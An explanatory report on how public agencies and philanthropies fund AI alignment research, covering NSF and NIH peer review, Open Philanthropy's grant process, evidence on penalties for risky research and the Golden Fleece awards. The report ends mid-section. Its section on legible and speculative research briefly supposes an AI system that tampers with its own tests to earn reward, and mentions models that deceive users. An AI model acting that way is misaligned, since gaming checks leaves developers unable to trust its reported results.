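# Peer review, accountability and risk tolerance in public and philanthropic funding of AI alignment research

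## How research grants are chosen, checked and answered for

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Companies that build AI pay for some of it. Much of the rest depends on research grants, which government agencies and philanthropies give to universities, nonprofits or individual researchers to carry out specific projects. Funders pay before anyone knows whether a project will work, so people have to judge proposals in advance and answer for the projects that fail.

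Government agencies in the United States and the United Kingdom mostly rely on merit review, also called peer review, in which outside experts assess each proposal against published criteria, often as a panel. At some philanthropies, a few staff members choose the grants, but one or two donors must agree. In both arrangements the central figure is the program officer, an employee who manages a set of grants and recommends, or in some places decides, which proposals get money. The arrangements differ in who else must agree and who is blamed when a project fails. These differences may affect which kinds of alignment research get funded.

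### A proposal at the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports basic research across science and engineering. When a university computer scientist sends it a proposal, a program officer first checks that the proposal is complete and follows NSF's rules, and can return it without review if it fails either test. Since December 2025, NSF can also return a complete proposal that describes the research in too little detail for anyone to judge.

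The program officer selects reviewers for each proposal that passes this check. Usually three to ten people from outside NSF review it, according to *Chapter III*, the review chapter of NSF's 2023 rulebook. A proposal may get separate written reviews, a panel discussion, or both. Applicants may suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid, but the program officer need not follow their wishes.

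NSF guidance previously called for at least three outside reviewers for most proposals, according to McKenzie (2026) in *FYI science policy briefs*. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) lowered the minimum to two reviewers, effective 8 December 2025, and allows one of them to be an NSF employee. *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), an NSF memo to staff, cites a 43-day government shutdown, a backlog of unreviewed proposals and a much smaller workforce as reasons for the change. By February 2026 the agency had 65 percent of the staff it had employed a year earlier, according to Cobb (2026) in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*. The staff memo keeps outside review as the norm and allows an in-house review only in rare cases when a program officer cannot obtain two outside reviews.

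Reviewers judge every proposal on two criteria, and a proposal has to satisfy both. Intellectual merit is the project's potential to advance knowledge. Broader impacts is its potential to benefit society and contribute to particular outcomes that society wants. For both criteria NSF asks reviewers to consider the same five things:

- how far the project could advance knowledge or benefit society;
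- whether its ideas are creative, original or potentially transformative;
- whether the plan is well reasoned and includes a way to assess success;
- how well qualified the researchers are;
- whether they have adequate resources.

A bold proposal can score well on originality but poorly on its plan, because applicants with the boldest projects often cannot yet say how they would recognise success.

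At NSF, reviewers only advise. NSF's *Merit Review Facts*, a page from 2008, states that most funded proposals do not receive "Excellent" from every reviewer, and that a proposal rated "Excellent" by all of them can still be declined. The program officer must also consider the whole set of grants. According to NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions*, the agency may take into account a proposal's potential, "with perhaps high risk", for transformational advances, or the need to build capacity in a new area. Formally, then, a program officer can back a risky proposal that reviewers liked only moderately. *Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026), from the National Science Board, which governs NSF, describes competitive expert review as the best method of awarding funds but also calls for program officers to have more power over decisions.

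The December 2025 memo moved partly in that direction. A program officer may now recommend an award without any panel discussion if the individual reviews support it. Panel members can no longer ask to discuss a proposal that the program officer has set aside. This may hurt a proposal with one enthusiastic reviewer and several doubtful ones, since the enthusiast used to have a chance to persuade the others in the meeting.

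Until recently, the recommendation then normally went to a division director, a career civil servant in charge of a group of programs, for final approval on scientific grounds. NSF is now dissolving its divisions into smaller sections and making career directorate heads responsible for grant decisions, according to the American Educational Research Association's bulletin *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026). *Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (Zhang, 2025) describes an executive order that gives political appointees a say too.

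After a proposal receives scientific approval, only a grants officer, who handles business matters, can commit NSF's funds. Staff may first check that the budget is reasonable, the applicant's organisation is financially sound and its accounting system can manage federal money. An organisation that has had no active NSF award in the past five years may face additional review. The scientific stage can take up to six months, and the business stage generally adds up to 30 days. Applicants, successful or not, receive the reviews with the reviewers' identities removed.

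NSF grant recipients must submit a final report and a separate account of the outcomes for the general public within 120 days after the award ends, according to *NSF Award Management*. Recipients that spend more than a set amount of federal money in a year also undergo a single audit, which covers the whole organisation. The auditor checks whether the recipient spent the money as the rules allow and kept the records to prove it, and does not mark a project down for finding nothing.

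### A proposal at a foundation

*Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky, 2017) describes how Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, chose its grants. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A program officer looked for promising work, questioned the people who wanted to do it, and wrote up the case for each grant. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Tuna then signed off on it. They questioned the program officer about whatever they found counterintuitive, and tended to defer to the person who knew the field best when a question was hard to resolve. Once the plans looked sensible, the grantee tended to get the money without conditions, in case the plans changed.

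Open Philanthropy was then trying out a "50/40/10" rule for how far the two should defer to a program officer. They wanted to understand, and feel excited about, at least half of the officer's grants. For another 40 percent, they only had to see how someone with more context might find the grant exciting. For the last 10 percent, they would defer entirely, even if they saw no case for the grant, as long as its possible harms were manageable. NSF division directors have no published allowance of this kind.

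Karnofsky preferred to trust people partly because, when donors judge each project themselves, program officers often end up recommending the grants they can easily justify over the grants they think best. Formal processes, such as proposal scoring at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, use expertise more reliably and protect against favouritism. But applicants learn to write for the criteria, and the more judgments a process combines, the less room it leaves for an unusual choice. Karnofsky thought such processes could be excellent for funders who want to minimise risk, but a poor fit for hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures.

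These are one grantmaker's impressions, from an essay explaining his own method, and Karnofsky offered no data for them. He also acknowledged that nobody has a quick and reliable way to pick the right people, and that the people picked may favour those they already know.

The contrast with NSF can also be overstated, because program officers at both institutions have to persuade somebody. At NSF, the officer writes for a superior who will have several expert opinions on file, and the officer has to explain any recommendation that departs from them. At Open Philanthropy in 2017, the officer wrote for two people who knew less about the field and had chosen to trust the officer's judgment. A lone dissenter therefore has an easier time at the foundation, but only if that person is the program officer.

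### Accountability and risk

Calling one funder "more accountable" than another fails to distinguish at least three kinds of accountability. Scientific accountability is owed to other researchers, who can judge whether a project deserved support and whether its results hold up. Financial accountability is owed to grants officers and auditors, who check where the money went. Political accountability is owed to elected officials and the public, who may ask why the government paid for the work at all.

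NSF is accountable scientifically, financially and politically. Reviewers do much of the scientific checking, and the business review and audit cover the finances. For political accountability, every award has a public abstract that must explain how the project serves the national interest, and anyone may request a funded proposal under freedom of information law. Political accountability can also affect existing grants. A 2026 draft rulebook would have let NSF end an award because of "changes in priorities", according to *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026). *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported that the agency has since dropped its plan to make grants easier to cancel, at least until the White House budget office settles its own rules. NSF (2026) expects the new rulebook to take effect early in 2027.

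A foundation's staff answer mainly to the donor and face much less outside scrutiny than a public funder's. Tax law requires the foundation to disclose its grants, but no legislature votes on its budget, and the procedure Karnofsky described does not require it to consult outside experts or explain rejections to applicants.

Risk can similarly be divided into three kinds. Scientific risk is the chance that a project fails to produce the result it seeks. Compliance risk is the chance that the recipient breaks the rules on spending, record-keeping or reporting. Reputational risk is the chance that a grant embarrasses the funder, whether or not the research succeeds. A large university with an untested theory presents plenty of scientific risk but little compliance risk. Compliance is the greater concern with a group of three people who have a sound plan for testing chatbots but no accountant.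 A careful study whose title would sound silly in a newspaper may carry hardly any risk except to the funder's reputation.

Funders can welcome one kind of risk and avoid another, as NSF and Open Philanthropy both do. NSF's policy makes room for projects with "perhaps high risk" of scientific failure, while its grants officers try to keep compliance risk as low as they can. Open Philanthropy's rule let a program officer make grants whose merits the donor could not see, but the condition about manageable harms still applied. In his remark about cautious government funders, Karnofsky lists the dangers of looking unfair, supporting low-quality work and supporting work for the wrong reasons. He does not list the danger that a good project, honestly chosen, fails, so an agency that guards against all three could in principle still fund many projects that are unlikely to succeed.

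### Legible and speculative alignment research

A modern AI system learns its behaviour in training, from data and from feedback on its outputs, rather than having developers write it line by line. It may learn something other than what the developers meant. For example, a system that earns reward whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Alignment researchers try to detect and prevent such failures, and to work out what would happen if far more capable systems had them.

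Some alignment research is legible, meaning that an outsider can judge its quality and progress. A team might write a thousand scenarios in which a model could gain by deceiving its user, count how often it does, and repeat the count after a change in training. Other people can check the result. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals issued with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, asked for safety research in roughly this form. Applicants had to state in plain English what they meant by safety, either mathematically or in terms of evidence, list the conditions under which the system would be safe, and explain how they would validate the claim. If a proposal lacked any required section, NSF would return it without review.

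Other researchers work on mathematical theories of agency. They try to define what it means for a system to have goals, to reason about itself, or to accept correction without resisting it. They hope such a theory would still apply to systems much more capable than any that researchers can test today. The work is speculative because its methods or assumptions are unproven, and experts disagree on whether it can succeed. Reviewers can evaluate only part of it. A trained mathematician can check a proof about an idealised agent, but a correct proof does not show that the definition behind it captures anything important about a real neural network.

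"Speculative" describes a project, while "pre-paradigmatic" describes a field with no agreed problems, methods or standards of success, though people often use both words for the same research. The second term comes from the work of the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that mature sciences work within shared frameworks, or paradigms. Physicists who look for a room-temperature superconductor in an unpromising class of materials are doing speculative research in a mature field, since everyone agrees on how to test the material if they find it. Conversely, counting a chatbot's false answers to a fixed list of questions is hardly speculative, because it will certainly produce a figure, but researchers may not agree on what that figure means for alignment.

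The two conditions cause different problems in merit review. With a speculative project in a mature field, the program officer knows whom to ask, but those experts disagree. In September 2026 Brian Stone, who is performing the duties of NSF's director, wrote in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) of high-potential ideas that "may be too divisive for committee consensus" and announced trials of other ways to review them. In a pre-paradigmatic field it is harder to say who the experts are. Reviewers from neighbouring disciplines will bring their own standards, and there is no standard answer to the question of how to assess success. Theoretical alignment research also has a small research community and fast-changing technology. NSF struggles to recruit reviewers in either case, its chief management officer told the National Science Board in February 2026, as Cobb reports.

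### A worked example

Accountability could change which grant a funder chooses even when everyone agrees about the science. Suppose grant A has a 5 percent chance of producing 50 units of benefit, grant B has a 90 percent chance of producing 2 units, and each otherwise produces nothing. The expected value, which is the average benefit if the funder could make the same grant many times, is 2.5 units for A and 1.8 for B. If the decision-maker also subtracts 1 unit for the criticism or lost trust that follows a visible failure, and every failure is visible, A falls to 1.55 and B to 1.7, so the decision-maker would prefer B.

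| | Chance of success | Benefit if it succeeds | Expected value | Expected cost of failure | Net value to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Grant B | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 1.70 |

Grant A has the higher expected benefit to society, but a decision-maker who is blamed for failures may still prefer grant B. If *c* is the decision-maker's penalty for a visible failure, A is worth 2.5 − 0.95*c* to them and B is worth 1.8 − 0.1*c*. B becomes the better choice for them once *c* exceeds about 0.82, less than 2 percent of what A would yield if it succeeded. In practice the threshold may be lower, because most of the benefit goes to other people while the funder takes the blame. A decision-maker who gives the benefit only a tenth of its weight will switch to B once *c* exceeds about 0.08.

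The visibility of failures matters as much as the blame for them. If half of all failures go unnoticed, A is worth about 2.03 and B 1.75, so A comes out ahead again. The size of the portfolio also matters if critics judge it as a whole. Twenty grants like A have an expected benefit of 50 units, against 36 for twenty like B, but there is a 36 percent chance that all twenty A grants fail. With sixty such grants, that chance falls below 5 percent. A large funder can therefore take on long shots more easily than a small one, unless its critics pick out the failures one at a time.

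The example also assumes that everyone accepts the 5 percent figure, but experts on speculative research dispute such estimates. Grant A has a higher expected value than grant B only if its chance of success is above 3.6 percent. A reviewer who puts the chance at 3 percent values A at 1.5 units and should prefer B, even if the reviewer neither fears blame nor dislikes risk. A panel that rejects a speculative alignment proposal may therefore be avoiding risk, or it may have a lower opinion of the idea. To find a risk penalty, meaning a fall in the chance of funding caused by riskiness alone, an investigator has to compare proposals of equal quality, using a measure of quality that does not already include the reviewers' doubts.

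## Do review panels at the US National Institutes of Health penalise risky research?

Alignment grants are too few and too recent for that comparison, but medical research offers far more data. NIH spent $32 billion on research outside its own laboratories in 2021, and its panels reviewed nearly 38,000 applications that year for R01 grants and their close equivalents. The R01 is NIH's standard grant for a project of the researcher's own design, and university biomedical laboratories rarely last long without one.

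Most studies of NIH grants find that risky work fares worse than safe work. They are much less clear on whether this is a mistake, since even a sensible reviewer would mark down a project that is likely to fail.

### How NIH scores an application

A panel of about twenty scientists, called a study section, reviews the applications in one field. Two to five of them read each application closely and score it on significance, innovation, approach, investigator and environment. They also give it an overall score from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), which need not be the average of the other five. After they present the application, every member of the panel gives it an overall score. NIH averages these overall scores and multiplies the result by ten, and its institutes then fund applications in order, starting with the best scores, until the money runs out.

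Institutes can depart from that order, such as to suit their mission, but they do so only about 5 percent of the time, according to Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) in *Choose Your Moments*. The average score therefore determines most funding decisions. NSF program officers have more discretion because their reviewers only advise. NIH funded only 16 percent of applications for new R01-type grants in 2015, so a small difference in the average score can determine whether an application is funded.

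### Risky grants and renewal

The largest study of the question, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), covers 103,164 grant cycles held by 37,222 investigators between 1980 and 2015. A cycle is one period of funding, typically three or four years, after which the investigator can compete for another. NIH renewed about 45 percent of the cycles.

In the latest version of their abstract, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk-taking as a choice made in advance, namely to put effort into a project whose possible outcomes are more widely spread, or less well understood, than those of the alternatives. They could not read the proposals, so they inferred the choice from the papers that each cycle produced. They used four measures:

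- **Extreme outcomes:** the gap in citations between the cycle's most cited and least cited papers, adjusted for the papers' age.
- **Disruption:** how far later researchers cite a paper from the grant without also citing the older work it drew on.
- **Pivoting:** the share of the papers' keyword pairs that the investigator had not used in the previous five years.
- **Standing out:** the share of keyword pairs that appear in no other funded proposal from the same institute and study section that year.

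Investigators with risky grants might also differ from those with safe ones. The statistical model therefore controlled for the investigator's gender, degree, career age, citations and earlier NIH funding, as well as the university's NIH funding, the year, the length of the grant and the panel that judged it. A second version also controlled for the number of papers and the standing of the journals that published them. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

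| Measure of risk | Shortfall in renewal rate of the riskiest tenth | Shortfall with research output also held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | 9.5 percentage points | 4.3 points |
| Disruption | 11.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Pivoting | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
| Standing out | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

The average renewal rate is 45 percent, so a shortfall of 9.5 percentage points makes the riskiest grants roughly a fifth less likely to be renewed. Much of the gap, however, arises because very safe grants do well. When risk is measured by disruption, the safest tenth had a renewal rate 8.9 points higher than the middle group, while the riskiest tenth had a rate only 2.2 points lower. With output held constant, the most disruptive grants did slightly better than the middle group.

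Neither column is clearly the right one. Panels consider an investigator's papers when deciding on a renewal, so if a model doesn't control for output, the penalty it attributes to risk may partly be a penalty for low productivity. But risky research can also fail by producing few papers, and controlling for output removes that part of the penalty. Azoulay and Greenblatt report both sets of results as correlations and do not claim that risk caused the lower renewal rates.

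New investigators, meaning those in their first R01-type cycle, faced a larger penalty for risk. Their chances of renewal fell about 80 percent more steeply than other investigators' as their topics stood out more. The decline was about a third steeper for extreme outcomes and a quarter steeper for pivoting, though the difference for pivoting largely disappears once output is held constant. For disruption, it was 15 percent steeper, which may be due to chance. Members of the National Academy of Sciences faced no detectable penalty for topics that stood out.

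More novel grants, by contrast, were renewed more often, and the advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty by counting keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. They illustrate the difference between novelty and risk with the discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which was a new idea but fairly easy to test. A panel can therefore like new ideas and still avoid uncertain ones. In alignment research, a proposal to run a new kind of test on the latest chatbot would be novel but not especially risky.

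### From renewals to first applications

NIH does not normally give outside researchers access to rejected applications, so Azoulay and Greenblatt saw only projects that a panel had already approved once. Their study therefore does not cover decisions on first grants. They argue that their estimates are a lower bound, because the first panel probably rejected some of the boldest proposals, and investigators who expect a penalty may never submit theirs.

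That argument is plausible, but a renewal panel, unlike the first panel, knows how the project turned out. Even if the first panel were indifferent to risk, more of the risky projects would fail, and the renewal panel would turn more of them down. The measured penalty may therefore combine a dislike of uncertainty with a reasonable response to bad results, and only the first would apply to a new proposal. The penalty on first applications could be larger or smaller than the one in the table.

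Other gaps in the data may bias the results in either direction. The sample leaves out grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures, so it may understate how badly unsuccessful risky projects fare. Azoulay and Greenblatt also count investigators who never applied for renewal as rejected by NIH, although they think most investigators did apply. They also have to assume that a project that was risky in one cycle remains risky in the next.

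The paper tries to check whether panels were penalising investigators only for departing from the approved plan. It reports a similar penalty for pivoting among investigators whose original proposals had announced a change of direction. In the February 2025 text, however, the figures for that group are identical to those for the full sample, including the number of grants, which looks like an error in the table.

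NIH could settle much of this with its records of all applications, funded or not. In a 2023 paper for Brookings, Azoulay proposed using them to test whether the penalty also appears in a grant's first cycle.

The closest existing evidence on first decisions comes from Europe. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research?*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) found that applicants to the European Research Council, a large public funder of basic research, were less likely to win a grant if they had a history of risky work. The difference was greatest for people early in their careers. The pattern also held among applicants who had written papers in the most cited 1 percent of their field, so a weak record does not fully explain it. But Veugelers and colleagues used the novelty of applicants' past papers as a proxy for risk, and those papers may not resemble the research the applicants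 proposed.

The results for newcomers matter most for speculative alignment work. Many of the people who might propose it have few publications and no earlier grant from the agency, and in both the American and the European data such people seem to be penalised most for taking risks.

### How individual reviewers react to risk

Risky proposals could be penalised because reviewers dislike them or because of how an agency combines reviewers' scores. Gallo and Schmaling, in *Peer review* (2022), directly tested the reactions of 605 experienced grant reviewers, about 95 percent of whom had recently served on NIH panels.

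Each reviewer read two short assessments of invented proposals, written as if by a colleague on the panel. One described a proposal with no weaknesses, and the other described one with a risky approach, a risky investigator, or both. According to a conference abstract of the same study, *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, the risky approach lacked pilot studies and the risky investigator had little experience of leading research. The description of the project's significance and innovation stayed the same.

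Most reviewers gave the risky proposal a worse overall score than the flawless one. The share was 65 percent when the investigator was risky, 79 percent when the approach was, and 88 percent when both were. In the statistical model, the odds of a worse score rose by a factor of 15 for a risky investigator, 22 for a risky approach and 36 for both. These estimates are imprecise (the 95 percent confidence interval for the investigator runs from 3.4 to 66), but all of them link risk to worse scores. Reviewers' opinions of significance and innovation also had less influence on the overall score when a risk was present. Gallo and Schmaling concluded that the evaluation of risks "dominates" reviewers' judgements.

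Their design cannot isolate a penalty for risk alone, because the proposals also differed in quality. They wrote the flawless assessment to describe a great proposal and the others to describe good ones. A missing pilot study makes a project riskier, but it may also mean that the applicant has not prepared well. The assessments were also much more specific about dangers than about benefits. Reviewers read that toxic side effects in the first stage would make the later stages impossible, but all they read about benefits was that the work had "high potential for translational impact". Real proposals for speculative research often have the same imbalance, since it is easier to describe how an unproven method could fail than what the world would gain if it worked.

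Only 4.5 percent of the people Gallo and Schmaling emailed in one group, and 7.7 percent in the other, completed the survey. These reviewers scored a paragraph of text, without seeing a full application or discussing it in a panel.

In a 2016 experiment, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to real proposals, so an administrator's choices could not have matched novel proposals with harsher reviewers. Reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

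This seems to contradict the renewal study, in which novel work did better, even though Azoulay and Greenblatt adapted their measure of novelty from Boudreau's. The results may differ because Boudreau's reviewers scored plans, while a renewal panel can already see whether a new combination of ideas has produced anything. If so, novelty hurts an applicant's chances most at the first application, which the NIH renewal data don't cover.

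### How averaging works against contested ideas

Averaging reviewers' scores can produce cautious decisions even when no reviewer dislikes risk. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 5, with 5 as the best (NIH's scale runs the other way). The first proposal gets 4, 4 and 4, averaging 4.0. The second gets 5, 5 and 1, averaging 3.67. A funder with a cut-off of 3.8 accepts the first and rejects the second, even though two of the three reviewers gave the second the top score.

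If the funder let any one reviewer choose a proposal, as some do with a "golden ticket", either enthusiast could get the contested proposal funded. Using the middle score instead of the average would also reverse the result, since the middle scores are 5 and 4. But a golden ticket could also fund a proposal with scores of 5, 1 and 1, which would be an improvement only if the lone enthusiast had seen something that the others missed.

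A single hostile score lowers the average less on a full NIH panel than in a smaller group. Nineteen scores of 5 and one of 1 still average 4.8. The greater danger is that the critic is one of the few members who have read the application closely and the others adopt the critic's view. An experiment cited by Azoulay and Greenblatt suggests that reviewers lower their scores more after hearing a colleague's criticism than they raise them after hearing praise.

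Carson and colleagues asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants how they would combine reviewers' scores. Each participant saw four sets of four proposals and ranked the proposals in each set by funding priority. Each proposal had a real title and abstract from an NIH grant, along with thirty invented reviewer scores, their average and a measure of their spread. Carson and colleagues varied the averages and spreads independently so they could see how much each affected the rankings.

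NIH's rule counts only the average score, but the scientists also preferred proposals that divided the reviewers. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in exchange for an increase of 1 in the variance, the standard measure of spread. The contested proposal in the example above has a variance of about 3.6, which at that rate is worth 0.36 points. Adding this would raise its score from 3.67 to 4.03, just above the competing proposal. The comparison is rough because the scientists used a nine-point scale.

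Participants whose own field was closest to a proposal were the most tolerant of disagreement about it. This does not conflict with Boudreau's finding that specialists score proposals in their own field more harshly, because a strict specialist can still recognise that disagreement among other experts does not necessarily mean an idea is bad.

In a second experiment, Carson and colleagues asked participants to build a portfolio of grants and then changed the budget. Participants cut the contested proposals when the budget shrank, but did not add noticeably more of them when it grew. A funder that becomes cautious when its budget falls may therefore stay cautious after the budget recovers.

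The participants were spending imaginary money, and nobody would blame them for a failure. The effect on decisions was modest. When Carson and colleagues applied the preferences of the closest experts to four sets of reviewers' scores, about 10 percent of funding decisions changed on average, compared with 5 percent when they used the preferences of the whole sample.

Scientists may also be wrong to see disagreement among reviewers as a sign of promise. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded applications that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed between 1999 and 2006. Papers from applications with better average scores received more citations, but disagreement among the reviewers made no difference. This is direct evidence against the idea that disagreement indicates promise, but the sample is small and leaves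 out the contested proposals that were rejected because of their average scores. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, found very few randomised experiments on how agencies should combine reviewers' opinions.

### Panels compared with officers

The best evidence against letting staff overrule panels as a remedy for excessive caution also comes from NIH. Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness studied NIH's fellowships for young researchers, where staff have much more discretion than they do with R01 grants. They compared people who won a fellowship because of their peer review ranking with people whom staff chose at their discretion. Peer review "more closely predicts high-quality science and future research independence", according to the University of Kansas' *Peer review process best method to determine scientific funding, study finds* (2020).

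This comparison is more direct than most in the research on risk, because both groups came from the same programme and their later careers could be followed. It is evidence against any general claim that programme officers are better than panels at choosing successful researchers.

It is weaker evidence about officers who choose risky applicants. An early summary of the research, *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Science?*, defines success as an independent research career with NIH funding. Fellows need the approval of other NIH panels to get that funding, so people whom panels tend to favour have an advantage in both the original ranking and the outcome. Staff also had other reasons for departing from the ranking. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* explains that institutes choose fellows partly to suit their current research priorities, so an officer may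 have chosen a lower-ranked applicant to fill a gap in the institute's programme rather than because the applicant seemed unusually talented.

Picking people who usually succeed is also different from picking the few who succeed spectacularly. An officer who practises hits-based giving would probably do badly in a comparison that counts how many fellows went on to a stable career. To judge such an officer, an investigator would have to compare the value of the largest successes across a great many grants.

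Panels have some ability to recognise good work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which grants with a score one standard deviation worse had 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact papers and 14 percent fewer related patents. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20 percent and found that the scores barely distinguished more productive grants from less productive ones. Given one of each, the more productive grant would have the better score only about 54 percent of the time. The little predictive power the scores had came from grants in the top 2 percent.

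The panels can still be useful, because most of their work is turning applications down. NIH funded 17.4 percent of the 39,337 new R01 applications it reviewed in 2007 and 2008, according to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. A study of funded grants alone cannot show how badly the rejected applications would have done.

A funder can also encourage risk by changing what happens after the award. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with a matched group of NIH-funded scientists. The institute, a private funder, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its scientists change direction, while NIH grantees face shorter review cycles. The Howard Hughes investigators produced more highly successful papers and also more flops, as one would expect if they were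 taking larger risks.

The comparison shows what scientists did with their funding, not which proposals NIH turned down. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also chose its investigators carefully, and matching on past achievements may miss the qualities it selected for. The institute may therefore have picked people who were already bold, rather than making them bolder through patient funding.

In 2021 NIH made only 106 awards under its own programmes for high-risk research, equal to 1.4 percent of the number of R01-type awards. Paula Stephan and Chiara Franzoni, in another paper for Brookings (2023), doubt that such programmes do much to promote risky work. They also think that R21 grants, which are smaller and shorter than R01s, do little to encourage risk-taking, because researchers use them to prepare for an R01 application and so have good reason to publish quickly.

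### Mistake or fair discount?

Some penalty on risk would be reasonable. Scientists may overestimate their own chances, and a panel that corrects for their optimism will mark down the boldest claims most. A project can also look risky because it is poorly planned or because other researchers already know why the idea will not work. In the worked example of grants A and B, a reviewer who believed A had a 3 percent chance of success was right to prefer B.

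Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for signs that the penalty goes further than this. They reasoned that a funder should tolerate risk most where it knows least, because it would learn most from a success there, so the penalty should be smaller for new investigators and in new areas of research. The penalty was in fact larger for new investigators. It was also larger in the most novel research for pivoting and standing out, but about the same as elsewhere for extreme outcomes and disruption.

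The steeper penalty for new investigators could instead come from sensible learning. A panel knows little about them beyond the results of their first grant, so it should give those results more weight than it would for someone with thirty years of published work. This explanation works less well for novel topics, where the investigator may be well known.

Azoulay and Greenblatt also borrowed a test from the economics of discrimination. If panels hold risky grants to a higher standard, the risky grants they approve should do better on average than the safe ones. Among renewed grants, patents cited work from the most disruptive tenth about twice as often as work from the middle group. They cited work from the tenth with the most extreme outcomes 46 percent more often, and work from the tenth that had pivoted most 36 percent more often. With research output held constant, the advantage remained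 for disruption and pivoting but disappeared for extreme outcomes.

A fair panel could produce the same pattern. Suppose three safe projects are worth 1, 2 and 3 units, three risky projects are worth 0, 2 and 4, and a panel renews everything worth at least 2. The two risky projects it renews are worth 3 units on average, and the two safe ones 2.5. To show bias, an investigator would have to compare risky and safe grants that only just won renewal, but Azoulay and Greenblatt compared averages.

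The evidence that panels penalise risk too heavily is therefore suggestive at best, but a funder may not need to settle the question to justify taking more risk. NIH's cut-off usually falls between the top 10 and 20 percent of applications, where scores barely predict which grants will be productive. An agency that chose the riskier of two applications in that range would probably give up little expected quality. To make that choice, it would have to ask reviewers to judge a project's importance separately from its chance of success, whereas NIH's overall score combines the two.

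## Political attacks on wasteful science grants in the United States

Politicians, like review panels, may make public funders cautious. For fifty years members of Congress, and lately the White House, have singled out individual research grants as a waste of taxpayers' money. Scientists often complain that these attacks make agencies timid, but it is less clear that they make agencies avoid risky research. Politicians may attack a grant because the project failed or because its subject sounds silly or partisan, and only attacks on failure inherently fall more heavily on projects that are unlikely to succeed.

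### The Golden Fleece awards

William Proxmire, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, announced his first Golden Fleece award in March 1975. It went to NSF for an $84,000 study of why people fall in love, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Fleece Award*. By 1988 he had given 168 awards (Andrzejewski 2022, *Expensive Consumer Credit Research Tainted With Bias*). Most of the awards were for financial mismanagement and pork-barrel development projects. The few that went to behavioural research drew the most sensational press coverage, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *All That's Gold Does Not Glitter*.

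The love study was by Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Hatfield, whom the association describes as pioneers in research on passion and romantic love. After the award, they received critical and even threatening letters and phone calls. Both believe they lost federal funding because of the stigma.

The second award, in April 1975, mocked Ronald Hutchinson's research on why monkeys clench their jaws. Hutchinson was looking for objective measures of aggression. NASA and the Navy helped pay for the work, hoping it would ease the problems of confining people in close quarters in space and under the sea. Several federal agencies had given him about $500,000 over a decade. Irion's *What Proxmire's Golden fleece Did For--And To--Science* reports that they withdrew one by one over the next two years. Hutchinson sued for $8 million for libel. The lower courts rejected the suit because they considered anyone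 who took federal money a public figure. The Supreme Court disagreed, but he never collected the $8 million.

Robert Baron, who had studied heat and aggression, fared better. Proxmire's press release recast his research as a study of how "scantily clad women" affect Chicago's male drivers. Baron explained to reporters what he had actually done and said the work Proxmire had singled out had cost taxpayers nothing. The press began criticising Proxmire, and he backed off. Michael Domjan, who received one of Proxmire's awards in 1988 for research on the sexual behaviour of Japanese quail, found the episode disturbing but says it had little effect on his career.

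Scientists like to tell a story, probably untrue, in which Proxmire mocked a study of the sex life of the screwworm fly and the study then helped to eradicate a major cattle parasite. The award's archives hold no evidence for it, according to the encyclopaedia article *Tongue-in-cheek award issued by US Senator William Proxmire*, and scientists did the screwworm research decades before the award existed.

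Some of Proxmire's complaints were serious. In 1976 he gave an award to NSF for spending $397,000 on a supposedly unbiased study of consumer legislation, because the agency had hired researchers with what he considered an overwhelming bias. An agency ought to take a complaint about fair selection seriously, however risky the research is. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which later revived the award, credits Proxmire with saving millions of dollars and encouraging everyone who handled public money to take extra care. A Hoover Institution essay calls it astonishing that some of the mocked projects passed peer review at all.

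### From silly titles to partisan topics

Proxmire retired in 1989, but other politicians took up the method. In 1998 Representative Mark Sanford demanded to know why NSF was studying ATMs. NSF explained that in this grant the letters stood for asynchronous transfer modes, a computing term. In 2003 Representative Patrick Toomey proposed an amendment to defund four NIH grants on sex-related topics, and the House narrowly rejected it.

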